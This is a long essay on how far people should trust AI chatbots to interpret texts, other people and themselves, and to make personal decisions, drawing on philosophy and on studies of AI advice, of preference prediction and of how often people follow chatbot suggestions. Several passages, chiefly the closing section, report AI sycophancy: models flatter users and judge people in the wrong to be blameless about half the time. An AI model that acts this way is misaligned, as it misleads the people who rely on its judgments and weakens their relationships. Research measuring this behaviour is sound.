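A model that could reliably predict which new novels the best critics would admire in fifty years would be worth consulting, whether or not it enjoyed them. But almost nobody can wait that long to find out whether its predictions are right. Hume tells a story in which taste is tested sooner. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Judgments about novels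 can seldom be checked this way.

AI models are also unlikely to be free from prejudice. The philosopher Aaron Meskin thinks that snobbery makes what people say about art less reliable than what they say about other things, and a model that learned from snobs may have picked up their preferences. A model may also be sycophantic when writers ask for its opinion of their own manuscripts.

Even a perfect critic could confirm only that certain authors are excellent, not which of them someone should love. Hume observes that a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and he sees nothing wrong with this. People choose a favourite author as they choose a friend, because the author suits them.

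### Who may interpret scripture

People already use AI to interpret religious art and texts. In October 2025, a staff member at the International Stained Glass Centre in Chartres demonstrated a free AI app that explains the stories and meaning of the cathedral's windows. Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026), by religion scholar Morgan Shipley, describes businesses such as GitaGPT, named after a Hindu scripture, and ChatwithGod, which offer AI advice on existential questions. The "millions" in the title are less certain, because Shipley cites a survey in which about one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, which need not involve religion.

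*The GPT Oracle* (Fortune, 2026), by the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari, compares chatbots with two traditional ways of seeking answers from scripture. Some Christians have opened the Bible at random and taken the passage they found as an answer. Users of the Hindu Ram Shalaka put a finger on a grid of 225 squares and follow a counting rule to a verse. Keane and Tewari argue that people trust both these methods and AI partly because nobody can see how the answer came about.

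If so, this helps explain why people defer to AI, but it does not justify their doing so. Consulting a chatbot can also leave a person with much less to interpret than opening the Bible at random does. She has to work out for herself how a random verse applies to her, whereas a chatbot can choose the verse and explain how it applies.

In some traditions, the authority of an interpretation also depends on who gives it. Catholic teaching, for example, reserves authoritative interpretation of scripture for the pope and the bishops, who make up the Church's teaching office. A scholar may explain a passage better than any bishop but still has no right to settle what the Church holds.

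A story in the Talmud is a stronger example. The rabbis are arguing about whether a certain kind of oven can become ritually impure. They outvote Rabbi Eliezer, but a voice from heaven announces that he is right. Rabbi Joshua answers that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands, even though no adviser could have a better record than the voice.

A rabbi's power to give rulings is a practical authority, like a judge's power to decide a case, and accuracy alone does not provide it. An AI that understood every verse perfectly could help a rabbi find precedents but could not rule in his place. Many Protestants, by contrast, think ordinary believers can read the Bible for themselves. They could treat a chatbot much as they treat a printed commentary, although those who believe the Holy Spirit guides the reader would still think that guidance was missing.

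Believers in any tradition can ask a narrower question, such as what the Catholic Church teaches about cremation. The answer is a fact they can look up, and an AI with a good record on such facts deserves the same trust here as on other factual questions.

### What someone else meant

The sender of a text message, unlike an ancient writer, can usually be asked what it meant. Suppose a man tells his girlfriend that he will be late, she replies "Fine," and he asks a chatbot whether she is angry. The answer is at least partly factual, because she either felt some irritation when she typed the word or did not. It may be only partly factual, because her feelings could be too mixed for "angry" or "not angry" to be simply correct.

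Suppose a man asks a chatbot what a woman meant when she replied "Fine." to him. The chatbot can draw on a good deal of information about how people write, including that a one-word reply with a full stop often sounds curt. But the man knows that she puts a full stop after everything, that she was getting on a train, and what he said to her at breakfast, which he may not have mentioned to the chatbot. Even a perfect prediction of how most people would read "Fine." would give him only something like its ordinary meaning, and he wants to know what she meant by it.

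The chatbot may still notice something he has missed. If he is anxious, he may have considered only the worst reading, and a list of other possibilities could calm him. But he can simply ask her, which gives him an independent check. He may prefer the chatbot because asking her is awkward, but that doesn't make the chatbot a better source.

Asking her makes sense because of what philosophers call first-person authority, the presumption that people usually know their own present thoughts and feelings better than anyone else does. If she says she was not angry and he has no reason to think she is lying, he should normally believe her. In Jäger's terms, she is an epistemic authority for him on this subject, even if she is not an expert on anything.

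### When people misread themselves

The presumption can fail. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Most of Krügel's participants made a similar mistake when they said that ChatGPT's advice had not influenced them.

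People can also be wrong about their own tastes. *My Delicate Taste* mentions a well-known author who was offended that Netflix kept recommending popular shows to him instead of, say, Pasolini's films. On reflection, he had to admit that the recommendations matched what he had been watching.

These mistakes are about why people did something or what they generally like, not about whether a shopper preferred the stockings on the right at that moment or whether the author felt offended. First-person authority is strongest for what someone is feeling or thinking now, and weaker for the causes of a feeling and for long-term patterns, which other people, or a machine with good records, may sometimes know better.

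If a woman asks a chatbot whether she is unhappy in her job or only tired, it could help by pointing out that she has complained about the same manager in eleven conversations since March. She should be more careful if it tells her what she feels. If it says she is unhappy, for example, she may start to see her days that way, remember the bad ones and conclude that it was right. Her agreement would then not be an independent check, because the answer helped to produce it. Notes on how she felt each evening, kept for two weeks before she asked, would be better evidence.

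### "Don't let me be a burden"

The daughter still has three possible readings of her father's remark. Suppose the AI knows how often parents who say such things mean each of them. Suppose also that the daughter remembers when he said it, which was the day after he visited a friend on a ventilator. If he had hospital treatment in mind, the remark was six times as likely to come at that moment as it was on either of the other readings. The probabilities, which are invented for illustration, change like this:

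| What he meant | From the words alone | Allowing for when he said it |
|---|---|---|
| He would rather go into a home than have her give up her work | 50% | 25% |
| He hoped to hear that he was no burden | 30% | 15% |
| He did not want hospital treatment to keep him alive | 20% | 60% |

The AI's figures could be accurate for parents in general and still lead it to the wrong reading of this parent. She would tell it about the ventilator only if she realised that the visit mattered, though it would then probably revise its answer. She might find it much harder to describe his tone of voice, or the joke he usually makes when he wants reassurance.

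Her father can tell her what he meant. His answer would be better evidence than the AI's reading or her own, but it would not be conclusive. He may have forgotten the conversation, or he may not have meant any one thing. He also worries about being a burden, so he may say whatever he thinks will make her feel less guilty, especially if she asks a direct question such as "Do you want to go into the home?" She would probably learn more by asking what he would miss about the house and what frightens him about staying there, and by comparing his answers with what he has told her brother.

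She also needs to know what he wants now, since he may have changed his mind after making the remark. If he has, his present wishes should count for more in choosing where he lives, even if the AI interpreted the remark correctly.

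## Why personal decisions depend on the person who asks

The daughter's last question was whether to leave her job and come back to look after her father. She has to choose even if neither option would wrong anyone, and an adviser who was right about every fact could still recommend the wrong option for her.

### The same facts, two answers

Assume for simplicity that she cares about only two things, her career and time with her father, and that an AI can estimate how well each option would serve them on a scale from 0 to 10. Keeping her post scores 9 for career and 4 for time with him. Returning scores 5 and 8. To compare the options, she multiplies each score by a weight, which represents how much that thing matters to her, and adds the results:

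| Her weights | Keep the post | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Career 0.6, father 0.4 | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.0 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2 |
| Career 0.4, father 0.6 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.0 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 |

The scores are the same in both rows, but the better option changes. With these scores, she should keep the post if her career gets more than half the weight and return if it gets less.

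An adviser can help a lot with the scores. The AI may know much better than she does how often people who leave a post like hers find similar work later. If her prospects at home are worse than she thought, so that returning scores only 3 for career, she should return only if her career gets less than 0.4 of the weight. The AI might also think of an option she has missed, such as working from her father's town for half the year, if her employer would allow it. If this option scored 8 on both counts, it would beat keeping the post unless her career got more than 0.8 of the weight, and it would beat returning unless her career didn't matter to her at all.

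No amount of research on jobs or care homes would show whether she gives her career a weight of 0.6 or 0.4. These numbers are artificial, and few people could put a figure on how much their work matters to them, but any recommendation to stay or go implies some weighting. If the AI doesn't know her weighting, its recommendation will reflect someone else's.

A person can tell an AI what matters to her, but it might not make much use of this. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four models on 22 medical cases in which the choice of treatment depended on the patient's preferences. The models always acknowledged the patient's stated values, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment should be. DeepSeek-R1's recommendations always moved in the direction the patient's values implied, but Gemini 3 Pro's did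 so only 62.5% of the time.

If the medical reasons for one treatment are strong, it may be right for the AI's recommendation to change only slightly with the daughter's priorities. But a reply that begins "Since family matters so much to you" is weak evidence that family affected the recommendation. She could test this by describing the opposite priorities in a new conversation and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

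### Learning the weights from a person's record

She may not need to say how much each consideration matters to her if an AI can infer it from years of her messages. The messages might show that she has flown home for every one of her father's birthdays, or that she has cancelled most of her planned birthday visits when work got busy.

The most developed proposal of this kind, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), concerns patients who can no longer say what they want. Its example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted to be kept alive. Relatives are supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen, but in studies they guess correctly only slightly more often than chance.

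David Wendler and Annette Rid suggested predicting a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age and background. Critics objected that this would ignore the patient's own values and reasons. Earp and colleagues, who include Wendler and Rid, propose fine-tuning a language model on material from the patient's own life, such as emails, social media posts and medical records, and using it to predict what she would want. Some critics think that even an accurate prediction would fail to respect her, because a machine cannot appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody requires relatives to appreciate a patient's reasons. If a husband correctly remembers that his wife would refuse a treatment, doctors still listen to him even if he never understood why.

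*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) describes a first working predictor, built with data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing. It was not a language model. It predicted with up to 70.6% accuracy whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The participants' partners were less accurate than even a version that used only demographic data. Knowing someone well evidently doesn't guarantee knowing what they would choose, so the daughter's family might not be much better than an AI at guessing how she weighs the considerations.

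*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues against using personalised AI models to predict what a patient would want. If the patient's record shows what she wanted, her family can read the relevant passages, see when she wrote them and to whom, and do without a prediction. If the record doesn't show this, the model will rely on what it has learned about people in general, while sounding like her. Marchegiani would use AI only to find the patient's own statements and show them word for word.

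The dilemma leaves out records that contain many weak clues but no clear statement. The daughter may never have written that her career comes first, but hundreds of small decisions about overtime, holidays and phone calls could together suggest that it probably does. Her brother could read about all of them and miss the pattern. A model could find the pattern and still misinterpret it, so it matters how well AI predicts what particular people will choose.

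### How well AI predicts particular people

The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since updated with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. From the interviews and surveys, Claude correctly predicted 72.8% of their answers to other survey questions, on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. The participants themselves repeated their answers only 79.5% of the time two weeks later, so there was not much room to do better.

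The same information did not help Claude predict how people behaved in economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. This exception is worrying because the daughter's decision also has real consequences, unlike an opinion in a survey.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, were less successful. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict 164 new outcomes, such as whether the person would share a particular article. On a measure where random answers scored 0.629, the model scored 0.748, hardly better than its 0.746 with demographic facts alone. The average correlation between its answers and the person's was 0.20, compared with 0.145 with demographic facts alone. Peng and colleagues compare the 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence.

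The test closest to the daughter's situation is in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026). An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and they then answered 25 dilemmas that required trading one value or obligation against another. GPT-5 predicted their answers with 40.0% accuracy after reading the interviews and 39.2% with no information about them. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants would have been right 40.7% of the time. The sample is small, but the results make it unlikely that the interviews improved accuracy by more than about three percentage points.

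Su and colleagues had a second AI look for the source of the errors. In 85% of the errors it examined, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. People had talked about their values and fears in general terms, which helped GPT-5 guess their personality type but not what they would do when two values conflicted. An interview with the daughter might likewise show that she loves both her work and her father, but not whether she is above or below 0.5.

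In the few cases where GPT-5 had the right evidence but misread it, it tended to predict that people would follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation, when they had been more pragmatic. A model with this tendency might predict that the daughter would go home because it would predict the same for anyone.

Training a model specifically to predict human behaviour helps. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chiron, a model trained this way, averaged 50.4% accuracy across 29 areas of behaviour, most of them covered by questionnaires, while leading general models scored between 39.3% and 41.8%. Better training and richer records may eventually allow AI to predict major life decisions, but these results are not yet a good reason to let it decide how much each consideration should count in one.

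Some people will also remain harder to predict than others. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) compares two participants in a privacy survey. One clearly distinguished sensitive from less sensitive information, and a model correctly predicted 83% of that person's answers. The other avoided mainstream social media for security but often searched for their own name online, and the model predicted 50% correctly. People who ask an AI whether to leave their job are probably more like the second participant, at least on that question, because someone with settled priorities has less need to ask.

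### What a perfect prediction would leave open

Even a perfect prediction would show the daughter only what she is going to choose. If she usually stays in jobs because she is afraid of change, an accurate predictor would predict that she will keep this one, but that would not make staying a good decision.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the question of what a patient would have decided from the claim that doctors should act on the answer. Acting on a prediction makes sense for an unconscious patient because she cannot decide for herself. When an adult can still decide, doctors should be guided by what she wants now. She can still think about her priorities and change them, so her past choices do not bind her.

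The daughter could use a prediction as a draft. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues welcome a suggestion that their tool could draft an advance directive, a document about future medical care, for a healthy person to correct and approve. An AI could similarly tell the daughter that she seems to prioritise work over time with her father, and show her the messages that suggest it. She might accept this, or be dismayed and decide to live differently.

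Earp and colleagues also concede that a patient who recovers may be unable to confirm what she would have wanted before, because illness can change what a person values. Making a choice can also change what a person values.

### Choices that change what a person values

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot rationally make some of their biggest decisions in the way they usually try to. Her main example, in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, is whether to have a child. Most people imagine what being a parent would be like and ask whether they would want that life. Paul argues that a choice made this way is not rational, whether or not they decide to have a child.

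The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes two difficulties in deciding whether to have a child. A person cannot know what parenthood is like until she experiences it, so she cannot say how good or bad it would be for her. Parenthood may also change what she cares about most, so even if she could foresee the experience, she would not know whether to judge it by her present preferences or her later ones.

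Caring for a failing parent may be similar. The daughter now gives her career 0.6 of the weight, so keeping her post abroad scores 7.0 and returning home scores 6.2. But a year of looking after her father might reverse her weights, and returning would then score 6.8 and staying 6.0. She would then be glad she had gone home, but if she stayed abroad and her priorities didn't change, she would be glad she had stayed. Asking which choice she would be happy with afterwards therefore can't settle the matter, since she could be happy with either.

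The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks people can still choose rationally by combining the preferences of their past, present and future selves. The daughter would have to decide how much each self counts. If she averaged her present weights with the ones she would have after a year of caring, her two options would tie at 6.5. She could break the tie by counting one self more than the other, but that would be another judgment about what matters, which she couldn't settle with facts about jobs and care homes.

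### What other people's experience can settle

A more practical reply is that she should find out how the choice turned out for others. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It would be reasonable to look, even without knowing what the experience is like. An AI that has learned from thousands of carers' accounts could therefore be a very good adviser. It could tell the daughter how their lives went, even if it could not tell her how hers would feel.

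The daughter would need to know whether those carers were like her. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of all women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural cannot assume she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. Similarly, most carers might be glad they did it, but most of those who gave up a job they loved might not be. An AI could search for people in the daughter's position more thoroughly than she could, but the closer the match, the fewer accounts there would be to rely on.

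Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, accepts that such evidence is worth having but doubts that it settles the choice. She is answering the psychologist Paul Bloom, who imagined someone deciding whether to become a vampire when the idea is disgusting but everyone who has become one loves it. Bloom points out that gut feelings can mislead, so perhaps people should trust the vampires. She replies that their testimony shows only that vampires like being vampires. People who have had a frontal lobotomy may also seem very content, and that is no reason to have one. If an experience makes people approve of it, their approval is not an independent check on whether it was a good choice.

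This objection is convincing about lobotomies because they damage a person's ability to judge, which caring for a parent does not usually do. A woman who left her job to nurse her father can often remember what she used to want, describe what she gave up and say whether it was worth it. Her approval may partly result from the change in her, but it is much better evidence than a lobotomy patient's contentment. Accounts from people who regret their choice are useful for the same reason, particularly if they can explain what they did not expect.

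More fundamentally, Paul argues that the choice is about what kind of person to become, and she writes that "this isn't something that experts, or even other people, should decide for you." Someone who accepts that parenthood would make her happier might still reasonably turn it down because she wants to remain the person she is. Likewise, the daughter could believe the carers who said they were happier and still prefer to put her work first.

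In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen thinks Paul gives too much weight to what an experience is like. He argues that people overestimate how much their choices will affect their happiness, and that other things that make a life go well, such as achievement, matter more. If he is right, the daughter can know a good deal about what is at stake without knowing how caring for her father would feel. She can foresee, for instance, that leaving now would mean abandoning a project she has spent six years on. But she would still have to decide how much finishing it matters compared with being there for his last years.

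### Choosing for oneself, even when one chooses worse

An AI might one day know the daughter's weights and how they would change, but many philosophers would still think she lost something by letting it decide. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that even very ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. This reason weakens as AI gets better at predicting people. But Mill also held that people develop their judgment only by making choices, and that a reasonably sensible person's own plan is best simply "because it is his own mode." The last two reasons apply even if an adviser would choose better.

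Joseph Raz, one of the philosophers behind the track-record argument, also limited its scope. He described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. He later held that authority is legitimate only on matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. A chemist's advice about dangerous mixtures of cleaning products easily meets this condition. A matchmaker's choice of a husband might not, even if the couples she matches are happier than those who choose for themselves.

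A natural reply is that following good advice is also a choice. In Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, the ethicist Nikolaj Møller (2022) imagines Ann and Greg, who want a child but worry about the effect on the environment. They describe their commitments to an app, which advises them not to have a child. Møller thinks they could reasonably follow this advice if the app is better than they are at working out what their commitments require. They would still be free to reject it and responsible for whatever they did. But he doubts that people will ever be comfortable making their hardest choices this way.

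Møller is right that following advice need not make a decision any less one's own. A woman who enters a convent and vows obedience gives up many later choices, but her life may still be her own, because she knows what kind of life it is and wants it. The daughter is in a weaker position if she follows an AI without knowing how it weighed her work against her father, because she chose the adviser but not the priorities behind the advice. If she decides how much each consideration matters, or sees the AI's weighting and accepts it after thinking it over, the decision can be hers even if the AI works out what follows from it.

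Her reasons may also matter to her father. He might be happier if she came home because she wanted to be with him than if she came because a chatbot recommended it.

It is hard to say how much worse a choice someone should accept in order to make it herself. By her own weights, the daughter would lose only 0.8 points by picking the wrong option, and she might accept that loss to make the decision herself. She would probably feel differently if the wrong choice left her destitute. How much she gives up by deciding herself also depends on how much better the AI's advice is, which experiments on people who follow it can help to measure.

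### Who pays for a personal mistake

Enoch's argument that people should defer so that they don't wrong others is much weaker for personal decisions. If the daughter misjudges how much her work matters to her, she will be the one who spends years in a life she doesn't want. Few decisions affect only the person making them, though, and her brother may have to do more if she stays away.

The person who asks will bear most of the consequences of a personal decision, so she has a strong claim to make it herself, and nobody should force the AI's answer on her. She may still decide badly, and because she has the most to lose, she also has the most reason to listen to a good adviser.

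Much of the harm may also come when she is older. If she gives up her post at fifty and never finds similar work, she could be living on a small pension at seventy-five, with priorities she can't foresee now. Since she can't consult her older self, she can ask people who are seventy-five now and once faced the same decision. An AI could help her find what others like them have written.

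## What happens when people ask AI to decide for them

Estimates of how often people bring personal questions to AI differ, partly because researchers count different things. Anthropic's figure of about 6% was a share of conversations. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. Both figures could be right, since someone who asks a chatbot about her marriage once a month may ask it about spreadsheets every day.

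Young people seem to be the most likely to ask AI to decide for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mentions a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice. In another, 30% of teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious.

Surveys like these don't show what people want from the AI. The daughter could ask it to decide whether she should leave her post, or ask what to consider before deciding herself.

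### Asking for a verdict

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues built a classification around this difference. They say that people use an AI as an oracle when they ask it to supply an interpretation, a judgment, a decision or a finished text. Each of these four oracle roles has a counterpart in which the AI provides material and the user does the judging. The daughter's messages might fall into the eight roles like this:

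| Task | Oracle role | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Interpreter: "Does he want to go into the home?" | Contextualizer: "What might he have meant?" |
| Judging conduct | Evaluator: "Am I selfish to stay abroad?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see my staying abroad?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I leave my job?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
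| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Tell my brother I'm not coming." | Editor: "Here's my message to my brother. Make it warmer." |

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each message to one of the eight roles, or to a ninth category for everything else, such as coding and questions of fact. Two people checked its labels by labelling 219 messages themselves. Agreement was above 70%, compared with 11% for random labels. Only explicit requests counted towards the eight roles, so if the daughter typed "I feel awful about leaving him", the message would go into the ninth category, even if she was hoping to hear that she had done nothing wrong.

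Cheng and colleagues applied this to two public collections, WildChat and ThoughtTrace. From WildChat they took about 60,000 messages with some personal element, sent in 2023 and 2024. ThoughtTrace is a smaller set that researchers collected from 1,058 people in 2026. In both, more than 90% of requests about understanding people or judging conduct asked for a verdict. Requests about actions divided much more evenly. People asked for a decision rather than options 44% of the time in WildChat and 45% in ThoughtTrace, and they asked for a finished text 56% and 52% of the time.

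Ordinary English may explain part of this difference. "Was I unfair to him?" is the natural way to raise the subject, and hardly anyone would type "What considerations bear on whether I was unfair?" When people ask about actions, "What are my options?" is as natural as "What should I do?" People also ask their friends whether they were unfair, and often they want a conversation more than a ruling. The researchers acknowledge that the 90% figure measures how people word their questions, not what they do with the answers.

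One of their own experiments suggests that people can ask an AI for verdicts more often than they ask a person, yet be influenced no more by it. In the experiment, 520 Americans talked through a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to accept a job offer. Some knew they were talking to an AI. The others thought they were talking to another participant, but this was also an AI, instructed to act like a person. Those who knew asked for verdicts in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for those who thought they were talking to a person. The conversations changed both groups' leanings by almost exactly the same amount.

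People's first messages hardly differed (29.7% against 26.4%, which could be chance), so most of the gap appeared later. People may therefore have asked the AI for more verdicts because of how it replied, rather than because they trusted it more from the start. Cheng and colleagues accept that the two partners' different styles could explain part of the result.

### Fifty-two chat histories

People may behave differently in conversations they expect researchers to read. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a tool that analyses a person's whole ChatGPT or Claude history and sends the researchers labels but not the text. Fifty-two Americans used it, and their histories contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

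Over those years, verdicts made up a growing share of what participants asked for on personal matters (r = 0.80 across three-month periods). Participants asked the AI more often to decide things and interpret people, and less often to map out approaches. But the early evidence is thin, since the first period contains 82 messages from three people and the last contains 23,714 from all 52. Requests for verdicts also rose from 7.3% to 13.0% of all messages, including those about code and facts, but that increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The AI models and the mix of people using them changed too, so it is hard to say how much anyone's habits changed.

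Participants had a poor sense of how they used AI. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked the roles they gave it, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. Random guessing among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked having the AI decide things fourth, but it was the most common role in their data. They ranked getting help with a judgment second, but it was second to last.

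Some of this may come from wording, because the survey called the first of these uses "Decide what I should do." Someone who types "should I text him back tonight?" may not think of that as handing over a decision, or may not like to admit it. Even so, a person who says she uses AI only as a sounding board could easily be wrong, since the survey's respondents misjudged what they had asked AI for and Krügel's participants misjudged how much its advice had influenced them.

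After seeing the analysis, 23 participants said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right and 4 wanted to use it more. Only 6 preferred an AI that would mostly tell them what to do, while 22 leaned towards one that would help them reach their own conclusions and 24 wanted an equal balance. One participant said they tended to let AI decide when they were under stress or facing something big, and to work things out themselves once life had calmed down. If this is common, people let AI make the decisions that depend most on their own priorities.

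The tool's wording may have contributed to the regrets. It labelled the two kinds of request "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself," and few people would be proud of making many requests of the first kind. The participants were also unusual. Of the 932 people who began the survey, 139 met the conditions, which included regular personal use and more than 50 past conversations. Only 52 of those finished, so the results show how some heavy users behave but not how common that behaviour is.

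### Acting on what the AI advised

Researchers can seldom tell from chat histories whether people acted on the advice. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a trial to find out. In July 2025 they had a broadly representative sample of 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed hobbies or interests. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

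By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Giving the AI background information about the person raised the share who followed advice on personal problems from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Religious believers were more likely than others to follow it. Zheng and colleagues had found that religious people ask chatbots for moral advice more often, but had not measured whether they take it.

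The trial does not establish that the AI changed what three-quarters of these people did. They were reporting on themselves, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Nobody knows what they would have done without the advice. A man who already intends to exercise more can follow a chatbot's suggestion to walk after lunch without deferring to anyone. No group received advice from a human, so the trial cannot show whether a friend would have had as much influence. However, people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, so at least some probably did things they would not otherwise have thought of.

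People who received advice were not measurably better off than those who chatted about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, health and relationships into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, which is unsurprising because hobbies are more pleasant to talk about. At the follow-up three weeks later, the two groups were almost level (difference −0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Three weeks is a short time to judge advice about a career, and some of the advice may have helped later.

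Participants' own assessments of the advice were more positive. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed advice on a personal problem answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The difference was just as large in the hobby group, which suggests that it had little to do with the personal advice. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to make changes, or more inclined to report that things are going well.

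The advice may still have been good. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI advice above the most popular Reddit replies, both overall and for effectiveness. Experts are less likely than the person with the problem to favour advice because it is comforting. But they judged how good the advice looked, not how things turned out for anyone who took it.

### A coin that knew nothing

In 2013, almost ten years before ChatGPT appeared, thousands of people used a website to toss a virtual coin over decisions they were struggling to make, although the coin had no information about them. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant leaving things as they were. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), an economist's study of the site, reports 22,511 usable tosses over about a year, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job.

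Two months later, about 63% of those who replied had done what the coin indicated. A random coin would have matched half of the choices even if it had no influence. For important decisions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, 56.1% of choices matched the coin, so people whose coin favoured a change were about 12 percentage points more likely to make it than people whose coin favoured staying put.

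The 75.6% in Luettgau's trial cannot be compared with Levitt's 56.1%. Levitt knew how many choices would have matched the coin by chance, but nobody knows how much of the AI's advice people would have acted on anyway. If the advice was sensible, that share could be large.

Levitt also found that, among people with important decisions, those whose coin had favoured a change were happier on average six months later than those whose coin had favoured the status quo. Chance divided these two groups, so this is better evidence than the finding that people who made changes were happier, since happier people may find change easier. Levitt (2021), the published version of the study, adds that those whose coin had favoured a change were also more satisfied with their decisions. Levitt suggests that people are too cautious about changing their lives.

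The results call for caution because the volunteers were willing to toss a coin over decisions as serious as divorce, and many had heard about the site from Levitt's podcast and blog. Fewer than half of the tosses led to a completed survey after six months. Levitt thinks his estimate of the coin's influence on behaviour is probably too high, since people who ignored the coin may have been less likely to reply.

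If he is right about happiness, people can gain from following an adviser whose record is no better than chance. The coin toss had no connection to anyone's job, but it could still help people who had hesitated too long by giving them a reason to act. So if the daughter lets an AI decide, leaves her job and is glad six months later, that is weak evidence that the AI understood her situation. A program that told every hesitant person to resign might have served her equally well, but it would have done serious harm to someone with debts and no savings. A fairer test would give some undecided people an AI's recommendation and others a coin's, and compare how they were doing a year later. If the two groups did equally well, the AI's knowledge would have added nothing.

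### Advice that takes the user's side

AI models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking. Their answers, like those of many human advisers but unlike a coin flip, can depend on what the person wants to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. The forum's users had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the models judged that the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of the posts. In response to more general requests for advice, the models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did.

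A model can flatter someone while disagreeing with her. If the daughter writes that she thinks she treated her brother badly, and the model replies that she did what was right for her, the reply contradicts her but may be what she hoped to read. So asking neutrally may not be enough to avoid flattery.

How much should she learn from a reply that takes her side? Suppose she is 60% confident that she was in the right in a quarrel with her brother. Suppose also that the AI clears 90% of people who were in the right, and 51% of those who were in the wrong, as the models did if the Reddit voters judged correctly. She can update her odds as she did for a second chatbot's opinion, multiplying 1.5 to 1 by the ratio of these rates if the AI clears her, or by the ratio of 10% to 49% if it finds fault. The last row shows an adviser who also clears 90% of people in the right but only 10% of those in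 the wrong:

| Adviser | Confidence if cleared | Confidence if blamed |
|---|---|---|
| The sycophantic AI | 73% | 23% |
| A franker adviser | 93% | 14% |

The AI's support should raise her confidence by only 13 points, whereas the franker adviser's should raise it by 33. The AI's criticism should still worry her a great deal, because an adviser that usually takes people's side seldom blames someone who has done nothing wrong. The danger, which a coin flip doesn't pose, is that she will give the AI's support as much weight as the franker adviser's.

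Cheng, Lee and colleagues then tested what such replies do to people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute, and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the Reddit users who had found them in the wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. On seven-point scales, the sycophantic replies made these differences:

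| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair things | −1.45 | −0.49 |

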